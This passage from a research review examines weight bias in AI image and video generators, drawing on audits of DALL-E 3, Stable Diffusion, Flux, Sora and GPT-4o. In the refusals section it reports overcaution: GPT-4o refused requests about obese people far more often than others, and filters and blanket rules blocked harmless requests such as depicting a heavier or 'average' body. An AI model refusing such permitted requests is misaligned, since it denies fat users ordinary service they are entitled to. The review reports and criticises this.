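| Stable Diffusion 1.5, positive | 1% | 92% | 7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, negative | 12% | 59% | 29% |
| Flux-1, positive | 20% | 66% | 14% |
| Flux-1, negative | 40% | 28% | 32% |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew overweight people about four times as often for negative traits as for positive ones, and Flux-1 did so more than twice as often. The bias therefore wasn't unique to DALL-E 3, although both models drew some overweight people for positive traits and DALL-E 3 drew none.

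Underweight people also became more common for negative traits, and their share doubled in Flux-1. "Poor" was one of these traits and may have had the same effect here as in DALL-E 3. The positive traits included "fit" and "attractive", which raise the same difficulty as "gluttonous", since "fit" comes close to specifying a body. Porikli and Porikli give results only for the groups of traits, so readers can't recalculate them without these words.

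Their results for actions are less open to this objection. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, 1 percent of the people doing something positive, such as studying, were overweight, compared with 22 percent of those doing something negative, such as fighting. In Flux-1 the figures were 0 and 20 percent. But 26 percent of people in Stable Diffusion 1.5 were overweight whether the emotion in the prompt was positive or negative, so a negative prompt was not enough by itself to produce heavier bodies.

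Sex and age could explain part of the pattern. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, men made up 37 percent of the people drawn for positive traits and about 90 percent of those drawn for negative ones. In Flux-1, the share of old people nearly doubled from positive to negative traits. A generator that draws older men for unflattering words may draw heavier bodies as a side effect. The overlap with sex and age is greatest for political prompts, which also produced the most extreme figures. Flux-1 drew every Republican as an overweight old man. All its body-type percentages for political prompts are multiples of ten, which suggests that they come from few images.

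Vargas-Veleda, Rodríguez-González and Marauri-Castillo (2025), in *Visual Representations in AI*, examined 705 images from a DALL-E system that they call DALL-E Nature and 750 from Flux 1. Their prompts described activities, such as watching television or shopping for clothes, and did not include character words such as lazy or greedy. In the DALL-E images, 65 percent of men were slim or muscular and 77 percent of women were slender. In the Flux images, the figures were 97 percent for men and 85 percent for women. Flux drew overweight men only when the prompt asked for them.

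These figures support the finding that fat people are scarce, but they do not measure what the systems draw by default. Some prompts asked for fashion models or people working out at a gym, who tend to be slim or muscular in real photographs too. Others asked for a person "within the BMI" or "outside the BMI", which has no clear meaning because everyone has a BMI. The study adds little about laziness, though it found that DALL-E placed slim women in scenes of "relaxation" or "laziness", which suggests that image generators do not always draw idle people as fat.

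Vargas-Veleda and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, estimate each person's weight, height, beauty and social desirability. Using a model for this makes large studies affordable, but other vision-language models have shown bias about body size. A model that rates fat people as less desirable would add its own bias to the measurement. Estimates of weight and height are safer to use if researchers check them against human ratings.

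### Prompts for "ugly" people

Two studies of "ugly" prompts did not record body size, so they do not show whether image generators also associate fatness with ugliness.

For *Draw an Ugly Person* (2025), Kwon, Yun and colleagues asked ChatGPT twelve times for words associated with "ugly" and kept the 13 most common. Most were words for character, such as "selfish", "arrogant" and "neglectful", and none referred to weight. In April 2025 they used these words and their opposites to generate 624 images with ChatGPT, Grok, Midjourney and Gemini. The unflattering words mostly produced white men, who were older when the prompt mentioned ugliness. The opposites mostly produced young adults, with more women and more people of colour.

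Kwon and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models to avoid negative pictures of minorities, which would leave white men as the default for unpleasant traits. If so, the results for body size would depend on whether developers thought of fat people as a group to protect. The researchers coded gender, age, ethnicity, hygiene and clothing, but not body size. They published their images, so someone could code body size using the scale from the DALL-E 3 study. This would be worth doing because the set covers four commercial products and includes "selfish" and "selfless", which are close in meaning to "greedy" and "charitable".

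Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, generated 5,984 images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and F-Lite, another open model. Their prompts described features that people tend to see as attractive, unattractive or neutral. Sixty women and non-binary people who regularly use social media rated 1,200 of the images. They judged 74 percent of the people shown to be in a younger age group and 86.5 percent to have lighter skin. Prompts with features seen as unattractive, such as "a wide nose", produced more sexualised images.

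The eight questions covered topics such as skin tone, age, nudity and apparent wealth, but not weight. However, Dinkar and colleagues point to a mechanism that could affect the weight of the people depicted. Many image generators accept a negative prompt, a list of things to keep out of the picture, and developers sometimes include "ugly". If a model's embedding of "ugly" is close to its embeddings of fat bodies, that instruction would also remove fat people, even though nobody requested thin people.

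### Newer generators

No published study appears to have repeated the DALL-E 3 test on a generator from 2026. Smith and colleagues found that audits of image generators focus on gender, race, age and occupation, and the newest audits mostly do too. For instance, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 for gender, race and skin tone.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) is the closest test so far. It covers OpenAI's GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana 2, and the open models Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3. The researchers took 1,831 stereotypes from two older collections and wrote a neutral prompt for each, such as "A person sprinting on a track field". A vision-language model then scored how strongly each picture showed the stereotype, from 0 to 5. All four generators averaged more than 3, and GPT Image 2 scored highest,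 at 3.49. The researchers had selected the prompts because Qwen-Image responded to them with stereotypes, so the averages would be lower for ordinary prompts. The results do show that 2026 generators still produce stereotyped images when a prompt leaves room for them.

Only 14 of the benchmark's 1,831 stereotypes concern physical appearance, which includes more than weight. For those 14, scores from both models that the researchers used as judges showed a clear lean towards the stereotype in Qwen-Image's pictures. A third model rated the pictures meant to show the stereotype as less stereotypical than those meant to show the opposite. Because there are so few examples and the scores disagree so much, the benchmark cannot show whether newer generators still draw lazy people as fat.

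Dai and colleagues also tested whether users can override a stereotype by asking for the opposite. Qwen-Image followed 72 percent of requests that agreed with a stereotype and 48 percent of those that contradicted it. If the same pattern holds for weight, the model will be less likely to follow a request for a fat, diligent person than a request for a fat, lazy one.

Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBias*, labeled body types in 66,240 images of people in 92 jobs, generated by Qwen-Image, Flux and two versions of Stable Diffusion. Depending on the model, 95 to 99 percent of dancers were slim, even when the prompt put them somewhere unrelated to dancing, such as a supermarket. But the only labels were slim, average, athletic, stocky and curvy. A fat person would have to be labeled stocky or curvy, as would many people who are not fat, so the study cannot show how often these models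 draw fat people in any job.

Repeating the DALL-E 3 test would be inexpensive, but 100 images per word may be too few to detect a smaller bias in a newer generator. The original test produced 18 fat people for "lazy" and none for "diligent", a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. If a newer generator produced 5 and none, the p-value would be about 0.06, which is too high to confidently rule out chance.

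## Pictures of health, illness and sport

Healthy people, patients and athletes can all be fat or thin, but an image generator has to draw each with a particular body. The captions in its training data are probably a poor guide to what these people look like. Photographs with "healthy" in the caption are likely to advertise exercise or diets, since people rarely mention good health when captioning other pictures.

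Words about health, illness and sport differ from "lazy" and "greedy" because body size has some connection with health and sport. A generator that draws healthy people as thin might therefore seem to reflect facts rather than a stereotype.

### "Healthy" and "unhealthy" in DALL-E 3

One of the 20 pairs of words that Warren and colleagues gave DALL-E 3 was "healthy" and "unhealthy".

| | Healthy | Unhealthy |
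|---|---|---|
| People drawn | 101 | 100 |
| Average score (1 = thinnest, 10 = fattest) | 3.22 | 3.38 |
| Lowest and highest score | 1.75 and 4.75 | 1.00 and 10.00 |
| Underweight | 46% | 54% |
| Normal | 54% | 32% |
| Overweight | 0% | 3% |
| Obese | 0% | 11% |

DALL-E 3 drew both the thinnest and the fattest people for "unhealthy", and these extremes cancelled out in the average. The averages for the two words are therefore almost the same, and the difference between them is not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

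Without the 14 obese or overweight people, the people drawn for "unhealthy" would have been clearly thinner on average than those drawn for "healthy". In the published figures, the scores of all 100 people drawn for "unhealthy" add up to 338. The 11 obese people scored at least 8 each and the 3 overweight people at least 6 each, which makes at least 106 points together. That leaves at most 232 points for the other 86 people, an average of no more than 2.70.

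The researchers used a t-test, which compares averages and so cannot detect a word that produces both extremes. Comparing the shares of fat people gives a different result. If both words were equally likely to produce fat people, all 14 would appear under "unhealthy" by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

The share of underweight people is less certain than it looks, because Warren and colleagues seem to have counted everyone with an average rating below 3 as underweight. Nobody drawn for "lazy" scored below 2.75, yet 5 percent of them counted as underweight. A person rated 3, in the normal range, by three raters and 2 by one would therefore count as underweight. Some of the 46 percent may just have been slim, although one of the published examples for "healthy" is a woman whose ribs are clearly visible.

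Thin people were common in the pictures for both "healthy" and "unhealthy", but fat people appeared only for "unhealthy". Warren and colleagues argue that this reinforces the idea that nobody can be both fat and healthy, and that it could worsen the treatment of fat patients, but they did not test either effect.

### Patients with 29 diseases

The largest study of generated patients is *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* (Wiegand, Jung and colleagues, 2025). It tested the prompt "Photo of the face of a patient with [disease]" in four generators: Adobe Firefly, Microsoft's Bing Image Generator, Meta Imagine and Midjourney. Fourteen of the 29 diseases mainly affect a particular group (for example, Alzheimer's disease in old people and prostate cancer in men). The other 15, including depression, HIV infection, type 2 diabetes and obesity, often carry a stigma.

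The researchers generated 80 images per disease with each system in February and October 2024. They ended up with 9,060 images instead of 9,280 because Adobe's rules blocked HIV infection and liver cirrhosis, and Bing stopped after 20 images of substance use disorder. Twelve medical researchers from the team judged the patients' sex, age, race and weight. Two rated each image independently, and a third joined when they disagreed. Agreement on weight was high (Cohen's kappa 0.84).

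The generators often got basic facts wrong. Adobe's and Meta's generators showed men with eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, and women with prostate cancer. White people made up between 28 percent (Meta) and 87 percent (Adobe) of the patients pictured, compared with 20 percent in real patient data. Only two combinations of disease and generator matched the real patients in all three of age, sex and race.

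For weight, all four generators drew almost everyone in the normal range.

| | Normal weight | Overweight |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | 96% | 3% |
| Bing Image Generator | 88% | 5% |
| Meta Imagine | 93% | 4% |
| Midjourney | 93% | 3% |
| General population | 63% | 32% |

The 32 percent in the last row comes from the World Health Organization and describes people in general, not people with these diseases. The study therefore does not measure medical accuracy for weight as it does for age, sex and race. Patients with type 2 diabetes are heavier than the general population, while some cancers and infections cause weight loss, so the right figure for a mixture of 29 diseases could be higher or lower than 32 percent. The World Health Organization figure is also lower than the 43 percent of the world's adults who are overweight, probably because it includes children.

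The low figures are more surprising because obesity was one of the diseases included. Patients with obesity account for 80 of about 2,300 images per generator, or roughly 3.5 percent. If a generator drew all 80 as overweight, they would make up nearly all of its overweight people in the table, leaving very few among patients with type 2 diabetes, heart attack and the other 26 diseases. Adobe's 3 percent is slightly less than the share of obesity images, so the raters must have judged some of its patients with obesity to be of normal weight.

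That result may be due as much to the method as to Adobe. The prompt was only for a face, and Wiegand and colleagues caution that it is hard to estimate BMI from one. High agreement between raters does not remove the problem, because two raters can make the same mistake about whether a face looks normal. The raters probably missed some moderately overweight people, so the true shortfall may be smaller than the table suggests.

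Meta's results show that progress on race does not necessarily bring progress on weight. Its images had by far the lowest share of white people, which Wiegand and colleagues suspect reflects stricter measures against bias, but their share of overweight people was as low as in the other generators' images.

### Weight differences by race and sex

Wiegand and colleagues also compared the weight of white patients and all other patients combined in images of the 15 stigmatised diseases, adjusting for disease, sex and age. Bing and Meta drew the other patients as heavier than the white ones, while Midjourney drew them as lighter. They found no significant difference for Adobe.

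The discussion mentions only that people who are not white were shown with heavier bodies, which does not fit Midjourney's results. More accurately, the direction of the difference depended on the generator. Combining Asian, Black, Latino and Indigenous people into one group could also hide opposite stereotypes, such as thin Asian patients and fat Latino ones.

The results for sex are also mixed. According to the paper, Bing and Meta drew women as heavier than men, while Midjourney drew them as lighter. However, the test statistics for weight in Bing and Meta are identical to those for age to three decimal places. This looks like a copying error, so the finding for those two generators needs checking.

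### Athletes and other people

Delaney Thibodeau and colleagues at the University of Toronto studied how image generators depict bodies in sport. They coded 300 images from DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion for body fat, muscle, clothing and other features. Their paper was published in *Psychology of Popular Media*, according to the University of Toronto's *New KPE study investigates the ideal body, according to AI* (2025).

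*How AI's distorted body ideals could contribute to body dysmorphia*, an article for general readers by Thibodeau, Sabiston and Gollish (2026), reports figures from 300 AI-generated images. Of the athletes shown, 98.4 percent were lean and 93.4 percent were muscular, and all wore revealing clothes. When the prompt asked for "an athlete" without specifying a sex, 90 percent of the images showed men. None of the 300 images showed a larger body or a visible disability.

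In the images, 68.4 percent of the men were lean and 54.2 percent were muscular, while 87.5 percent of the women were thin. These figures probably combine athletes with other people. University Affairs' *AI bots push beauty stereotypes* reports that 120 of the images came from prompts that did not mention sport, such as "a full-body portrait photo image of a female". If half of those images showed women, 87.5 percent of the 60 women would be 52.5, which is not a whole number. The percentages by sex therefore don't show how the generators depicted men and women when the prompt did not mention sport.

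*The ‘Ideal’ Body According to AI*, a conference abstract probably from an early stage of the same project, reports results separately for athletes and non-athletes. It covers 48 images from the same three generators, half of them of athletes. All the athletes and 95.6 percent of the non-athletes had low or very low body fat. Among athletes, 91.7 percent were highly muscular, compared with 37.5 percent of non-athletes. In this small sample, asking for an athlete mainly added muscle, because nearly everyone was already lean. In the full study, Thibodeau and colleagues report more variety in body size among non-athletes, although evidently none were fat.

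Depicting athletes as lean is partly accurate, since distance runners and gymnasts tend to be lean. But three hundred images with no larger bodies leave out shot-putters, rugby props and sumo wrestlers, who compete at high weights, as well as the many fat people who play sport at weekends.

### Pictures of obesity itself

*The thinness of GenAI* (Sobey, 2025) examined 649 images from nine free generators. Compared with images from prompts that did not mention body size, those from prompts for a larger body showed fewer positive facial expressions and contained more mistakes and anomalies. Some also broke the generators' own content rules. One likely reason for the mistakes is that the models were trained on fewer pictures of fat people.

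The less cheerful faces make it more plausible that some of the gloomier captions in the study by Howard and colleagues accurately described the generated pictures.

There is much less evidence on missing heads. In The Medical Atlas' *The “Headless Fatty” Haunts knownwell*, a writer on digital health describes asking Whisk, a Google image generator, for an overweight person eight times. Only one of the eight pictures included a face. With so few pictures, the true share of headless ones could be anything from about half to nearly all. The writer also did not ask for a thin or a tall person, so Whisk may crop people whenever a prompt mentions only their body.

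The result resembles a pattern in news photographs. *Obesity stigma in online news*, a study of 549 pictures from September 2009, found that heads were missing significantly more often when the person was fat. It classed 72 percent of the pictures of fat people as stigmatising. A generator trained on many such pictures could learn to crop fat people's heads out too.

Weitze and Weitze (2025), in *Media & Research Roundup*, a newsletter column of the American fat-rights group NAAFA, briefly mention another source's finding that AI images often surround fat people with unhealthy food. They give no figures. The food and couches in the DALL-E 3 study came from prompts for traits, not for obesity. Nobody appears to have published a count of food, couches or missing heads in pictures generated for the word "obesity".

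Such a count would be easy to make. *A Visual Content Analysis of Stigma Communication* (2023), Rao and colleagues' study of news pictures, already lists stigmatising features, and researchers could look for the same features in generated images. They would need a comparison group, such as pictures of people with asthma, to see which features are specific to obesity.

Anyone choosing a picture can also use the list as a reminder to include the person's face, show them fully dressed, and avoid fast food and television. Wiegand and colleagues add that users should select generated images that match the real patients with a disease, though users must know who those patients are to do this.

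### Whether the link with ill health is accurate

Fat people may have a higher average risk of certain diseases. That is different from claiming that illness is visible in a particular fat person, or that fat people are to blame for their illnesses. Someone who argued that a generator is accurate when it draws unhealthy people as fat, because fatness is linked with disease, would be confusing these claims.

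Most doctors accept that obesity raises the average risk of disease. *“Digital Clinicians” Performing Obesity Medication Self-Injection Education*, a trial of AI-generated teaching videos, cites reports that obesity is involved in up to 80 percent of type 2 diabetes cases and 43 percent of cardiovascular incidents. *A Practical Perspective on Confronting the Obesity Epidemic*, a medical review, also reports notable health benefits when people lose 5 to 10 percent of their weight. Some of those benefits could come from better food and more exercise rather than the weight loss, but it would be hard to explain all the evidence on diabetes that way.

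Scholars and activists who reject the medical view of weight do so for different reasons. Warren and colleagues say that mainstream medicine treats weight as always directly related to health, and they use BMI categories in their study without endorsing that view. Weitze and Weitze go further and write that moderately fat people live longer. Some large studies have found the lowest death rates among people classed as overweight. Epidemiologists dispute what this means, because serious illness often causes weight loss, which raises the death rate among thinner people. The finding also does not apply to severe obesity.

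A middle position is possible. *Framing obesity* (2026), an article in the medical journal *Obesity Science & Practice*, calls for research that puts health outcomes ahead of weight loss. A doctor could follow that advice and still believe that obesity raises the risk of diabetes.

Even if the medical view of average risk is entirely right, it supports few conclusions about any one person. The 80 percent figure is the share of diabetes cases that involve obesity, not the share of obese people who have diabetes. If 400 of 1,000 adults are obese and 100 have type 2 diabetes, 80 of them obese, then 20 percent of the obese adults have type 2 diabetes.

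Obese adults with diabetes: 80 ÷ 400 = 20 percent

Other adults with diabetes: 20 ÷ 600 = 3 percent

In this invented example, obese people are six times as likely to have diabetes, but a captioning model that wrote "diabetes" under every picture of an obese person would still be wrong four times out of five.

The trial of teaching videos uses a medical definition of obesity, "abnormal or excessive accumulation of fat that poses a health risk". Obesity is unhealthy by this definition, but nobody can identify it from a photograph, which shows a person's size and not whether their fat is a risk to them.

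### Whether the generators reflect the real risk

The accuracy defence also fails on DALL-E 3's own figures. About 42 percent of American adults are obese. Suppose an obese adult were only half as likely as anyone else to be healthy. Obese people would still make up more than a quarter of healthy adults:

(0.42 × 0.5) ÷ (0.42 × 0.5 + 0.58) = 0.21 ÷ 0.79 = 27 percent

If obese American adults were only a tenth as likely as other adults to be healthy, they would still make up 7 percent of healthy adults, or about seven of the 101 people DALL-E 3 drew for "healthy". It drew no obese people for that word. It also drew too few for "unhealthy", where they made up 11 percent. If weight had no connection with health, 42 percent of unhealthy American adults would be obese, and the real connection should push that share higher.

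The patient images also appear medically inaccurate. If the generators had learned that fat people are more often ill, their patients should be heavier than average, but only 3 to 5 percent looked overweight. By comparison, DALL-E 3 drew 14 percent of "unhealthy" people as fat. The comparison is rough because different generators produced the two sets and one set showed only faces. The difference may still be real, since people use "unhealthy" for food and habits as well as illness, while "a patient with lung cancer" refers only to illness. The generators may associate fatness with bad habits more than with disease.

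Claims about fat people's habits easily turn into blaming them for their weight, which the medical evidence on genes and hormones does not support. Warren and colleagues object to DALL-E 3's images for "gluttonous" partly because the images exaggerate how far overeating explains fatness.

The setting of a picture often determines what a viewer concludes from it. A picture of a fat woman having her blood pressure measured illustrates a risk that doctors also check for in thin people. If the same woman is eating a burger on a couch, the picture suggests that she brought the illness on herself. A leaflet about type 2 diabetes could show mostly fat patients and be accurate, provided it showed them as it would anyone else with the disease.

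## Refused requests, mocking videos and the effect on viewers

Companies add rules and filters to their models before release, so users see only what these let through. Most of the evidence on how these restrictions affect fat people comes from OpenAI's products.

### Sora and "a fat person running"

WIRED's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025) tested Sora, OpenAI's video generator, by running 25 short prompts ten times each. When a prompt didn't mention the person's body, the people in its videos looked slim or athletic. When the prompt was "A fat person running", seven of the ten videos showed people who were clearly not fat.

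Ten videos are a small sample, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. Even at the low end, a plain request would fail about one time in three. Failing such a request is worse than leaving fat people out by default, because the user specifically asked for a fat person. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told WIRED that users who try to avoid a stereotype may be unable to.

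Amy Gaeta, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, calls the result an "indirect refusal". An ordinary refusal comes with a message, so the user knows to reword the request or complain. Sora instead produced a video of somebody else, and the user couldn't tell whether the request had broken a rule or the model had failed.

WIRED mentions two possible causes: Sora's training data may include few fat people running, or content moderation may have interfered.

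The results of another WIRED prompt make the first explanation plausible. Four of the ten videos for "A white person running" showed a Black runner in white clothes, which looks like an error in interpreting the prompt rather than the result of a rule. Image generators also associate body types with activities. Kolli and colleagues found that nearly all the dancers they generated were slim, even in a supermarket. If most runners in Sora's training videos were slim, "running" could have outweighed "fat" in the same way.

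But some evidence supports moderation as an explanation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, OpenAI's earlier policies blocked requests such as "make the person heavier". That rule concerned images, and OpenAI has not said whether Sora had a similar one. Sora could also expand short prompts into long descriptions, and dropping the word "fat" during that step would have produced these videos too.

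The training data seems the more likely cause, since a rule against the word "fat" would probably have produced an error message. A few more prompts could have helped settle this. If Sora had generated fat people reading but not fat people running, that would have indicated that it accepted the word and had trouble with running. WIRED did not report such a comparison, and OpenAI has since closed Sora.

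OpenAI spokesperson Leah Anise said that bias is an industry-wide problem and that the company researches changes to its training data and to users' prompts. OpenAI declined to give details, except to say that Sora's videos do not depend on what it might know about the user's identity. In its Sora documentation, OpenAI also warned that "overcorrections can be equally harmful".

### GPT-4o's refusals

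GPT-4o openly refused requests. Howard and colleagues counted how often the May 2024 version declined to give five keywords about the characteristics of a person in a generated picture.

| Share of requests refused | Obese | Skinny | Tattooed | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Women | 5.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.7% |

GPT-4o refused requests about obese people at about five times the rate for everyone else. Each percentage is based on roughly 2,400 requests, so it refused about 140 requests about obese women and about 36 about skinny women. That gap is too large to be due to chance. The older GPT-4 Vision had refused more than a fifth of requests about fat people, so the problem had become smaller, though differences between the two tests may account for part of the drop.

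As with GPT-4 Vision, Howard and colleagues suspect that a filter catches insults after the model has written them. OpenAI may also have trained the model itself to avoid judging fat people. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because they see only the refusal in both cases.

At these rates, GPT-4o would refuse about six requests if a fat woman submitted 100 photographs of herself with this prompt, and about one if a young woman did. Howard and colleagues give refusal rates only for the keyword prompt, which invites a judgement. Refusal rates for plain descriptions, which matter most to blind users, could be lower.

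### Filters on words such as "lazy"

DALL-E 3 sometimes returned error messages that cited a content filter or the safety system. Warren and colleagues received these for many of their prompts, including the trait words "lazy", "disgusting" and "gross". Running the same prompt again eventually produced a picture in every case.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes several safeguards that could have caused the errors. Classifiers check the user's messages, and blocklists catch certain words. ChatGPT rewrites the prompt, partly to make it comply with OpenAI's guidelines, and more classifiers check the finished picture. A fixed list that contained "lazy" would have blocked the prompt every time. Because the errors were intermittent, they probably came from a step whose result varies, such as rewriting the prompt or generating the picture.

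Filtering may have affected the finding that 18 percent of the people drawn for "lazy" were fat, because the figure covers only the pictures that passed the filter. If the filter blocked demeaning pictures of fat people, it would have lowered the share, and the unfiltered model would be more biased than the published result suggests. Warren and colleagues don't report how many attempts failed or at which layer.

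Some users have had requests blocked even though they asked for nothing insulting. One user complained in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Concerns Regarding Representation and Inclusivity in Image Generation (DALL E 3)*, that DALL-E 3 had refused to draw a body described only as "average". A single complaint doesn't show how common such refusals were, or whether something else in the request triggered the block.

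### How a rule against insults can exclude fat people

A filter can check words and pictures but usually not the reason for a request. A rule against making people heavier would block requests from a fat woman who wants to see herself in a wedding dress at her real size, a clothes shop that wants a larger model in its catalogue, and a schoolboy who wants to make a classmate look fat. It wouldn't affect thin users, because the default body already looks like theirs.

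The schoolboy can also get around the rule more easily than the others, so it hinders the people it should protect more than it hinders him. He can ask for a chair that breaks when someone sits on it, or use another company's product, and the joke still works. The woman needs her own body in the picture, and she can't request that without mentioning its size.

Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, raised a related objection in March 2025, when the company released a new image generator in ChatGPT. She wrote that blocking "make this person heavier" had implied that being heavier was offensive. When TechCrunch tried such requests on the new generator, it carried them out. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Willison, 2025) quotes Jang describing a shift from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to preventing real-world harm.

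The change restored a service to fat users, but it also made it easier to alter someone's photograph to mock them. A rule against harassing real people would prohibit that use and still allow the wedding dress request. Such a rule is harder to enforce because a company has to know who is in the picture and what the user plans to do with it.

Companies could at least measure how often their filters block harmless requests to depict each group. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports how often harmless material got past Sora 2's filters, from 94.6 percent in tests about self-harm to 99.1 percent in tests about extremism and hate. It does not break these figures down by who appears in the video. An average can hide large differences between groups. In the test by Howard and colleagues, GPT-4o answered about 98 percent of requests across all ten types of person, but the rate differed by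 body size.

### Videos that mock fat people

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with an app for sharing short videos. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) promoted the model as more realistic and more accurate about physics. People soon used both qualities to make jokes about heavy bodies.

Wilkins, in *Sora Is Being Used to Brutally Mock Fat People*, describes clips that circulated on other platforms:

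| Scene | Reported reach |
|---|---|
| A woman bungee jumps, the bridge gives way and she hits the river with a huge splash | Almost 900,000 likes on Instagram |
| A heavyset delivery driver falls through a wooden porch | Over 350,000 likes on Instagram |
| A Black woman falls through the floor of a KFC | 56,000 likes on Instagram |
| A ranking of six "Sora AI fat videos", two of them about animals | 233,000 views on YouTube |

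In another clip, a man eats a giant chicken burger, swells up and floats into the sky. Wilkins also found clips of fat Olympics, fat trampoline jumpers and fat people stealing food.

The three Instagram clips alone collected about 1.3 million likes, and even more people would have seen them. But Wilkins chose prominent examples rather than sampling the platforms, so his article doesn't show what share of Sora 2's videos mocked fat people. The likes also don't show how many viewers enjoyed the mockery and how many just enjoyed the special effects.

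Most of these scenes are about body weight breaking floors and bridges. The scenes with the burger and the stolen food suggest greed. Laziness hardly appears, and the delivery driver, for example, is working when the porch collapses. The videos are more openly cruel than DALL-E 3's pictures of fat people on couches, but the stereotype is somewhat different.

Judging by the mocking videos, Sora 2 could generate fat people jumping, walking and competing in sports, at least when the joke depended on their size. WIRED tested the first Sora, a different model, so the videos do not settle why it failed to generate a fat runner. They do show that the technology could do so within a year.

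Some viewers thought the clips were real. Commenters on the video of the delivery driver discussed whether he or the homeowner was at fault. Videos downloaded from the Sora app carried a moving watermark, but Fast Company reported that those made through the API, which lets other software use the model, had no distinguishable watermark and cost 10 cents a second. Its reporter took about 20 minutes to write a program that produced videos automatically for about a dollar each. By October 2025, Sora videos were flooding TikTok and Instagram Reels, according to Michigan Public (2025).

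### What OpenAI's rules covered

When Sora 2 launched, OpenAI's policies prohibited content that threatened, harassed or defamed others. That rule applies more clearly to a video mocking a real classmate than to one mocking an invented woman on a bridge. OpenAI tested its filters on sexual content, self-harm, violence, political persuasion, and extremism and hate. The published results contain no category for bullying or for mocking people's bodies.

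The rules for the app's own feed went further. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (version dated 3 February 2026) lists bullying and "appearance-based critiques or comparisons" among the things OpenAI might remove. A clip that ridicules a fat woman's weight could fall under either. This version came after the wave of videos, though, and it covered only sharing within Sora. Once someone had posted a clip on Instagram, Instagram's rules determined whether it stayed up.

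Users who let others put them in videos could also choose a stricter setting. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, it limited major changes to a person's appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. It could stop a friend from making a user look fat as a joke, but it did not cover invented characters.

Written rules are also weak evidence of enforcement. In *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist and harmful content*, the campaign group Ekō reports that its researchers opened teenage accounts and quickly generated racist caricatures and scenes of school shootings. They did not test videos about body size, but OpenAI had said its filters covered the kinds of content they generated.

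### After Sora

OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September 2026 as the closing date for the API, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and OpenAI's desire to focus on other products, not to the mocking videos. The closure did not itself remove clips already posted on other platforms.

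OpenAI offers the public no direct successor to Sora and points former users to image creation in ChatGPT. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the model might return. Under the plan, as summarised by 杨 (2026) in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, a start-up whose founders include the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg would turn Sora into a tool for professional film-makers. The two sides had not agreed terms. xAI and Google have continued to develop video generators, so people who want to make such clips have alternatives.

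People have continued to ridicule bodies with other tools. In *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots*, Harrison Dupré (2026) describes accounts on X that alter photographs of celebrities, apparently for a share of advertising money. One account posted a picture of the singer Miley Cyrus looking emaciated and, a week later, another of her looking several sizes larger, and asked how her body had changed so fast. The second picture, presented as shocking, was an old photograph of the actress Lena Dunham with Cyrus's face added.

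Harrison Dupré (2026), in *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products*, reports that apps, including some for tracking GLP-1 weight-loss drugs, use synthetic images of crying women to attract customers on TikTok.

### How pictures change viewers' judgements

Likes don't show whether any of this changes what people believe. The relevant evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to see different pictures.

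News photographs can affect attitudes to fat people. In a 2011 experiment, the psychologists Kimberly McClure, Rebecca Puhl and Chelsea Heuer gave adults a neutral news story about obesity with a photograph of a fat person. Those who saw an unflattering photograph expressed more negative attitudes to fat people than those who saw a flattering one. The experiment measured attitudes soon after participants saw one photograph, so it does not show how long the effect lasts or whether repeated exposure adds to it.

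Warren and colleagues argue that the absence of fat people from DALL-E 3's pictures could also increase stigma, and they cite earlier work on mass media in support.

Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested generated pictures on viewers, but for attractiveness rather than body size. They first audited 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026. Their prompts combined 14 racial, ethnic and national categories with two sexes and eight jobs, and never mentioned looks. They compared the resulting 51,300 faces with photographs of real people.

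A group of 550 American adults rated the attractiveness of faces in a sample of these pictures on a scale from 1 to 7. The real photographs averaged 3.10. Faces from each of the 23 generators with enough ratings averaged 0.34 to 2.06 points higher. Newer versions were not clearly more realistic in this respect. The gap shrank from 2.06 to 1.81 points between two OpenAI models but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 over three versions of Midjourney.

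Alvero and colleagues then ran a hiring simulation with 570 other American adults, who rated applicants for a customer service job based on written qualifications and a photograph. The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups and mixed a different set of faces in with the other applicants for each group. One group saw eight real faces, another saw retouched versions of the same faces, and the third saw eight AI-generated faces that earlier raters had found very attractive (5.75 on average, against 2.99 for the real faces).

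All three groups also rated the same twelve real candidates, so any consistent difference in those ratings must come from the other faces each group had seen.

| Ratings of the twelve real candidates | After real faces | After AI-generated faces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would advance to an interview | 77.4% | 72.5% | −4.9 percentage points |
| Hireability | 5.26 | about 5.11 | −0.15 points |
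| Trustworthiness | 5.22 | about 5.05 | −0.17 points |

Among 100 real candidates, about five fewer would get an interview. These effects are small, and the evidence for two of them is not very strong (p = 0.037 for interviews and 0.042 for hireability). It is stronger for trustworthiness (p = 0.007). Retouched faces had almost no effect, but the retouching was mild and left them far less attractive than the generated faces. The experiment therefore can't show whether the AI faces had an effect because they were attractive or because of something else about them, such as their polish.

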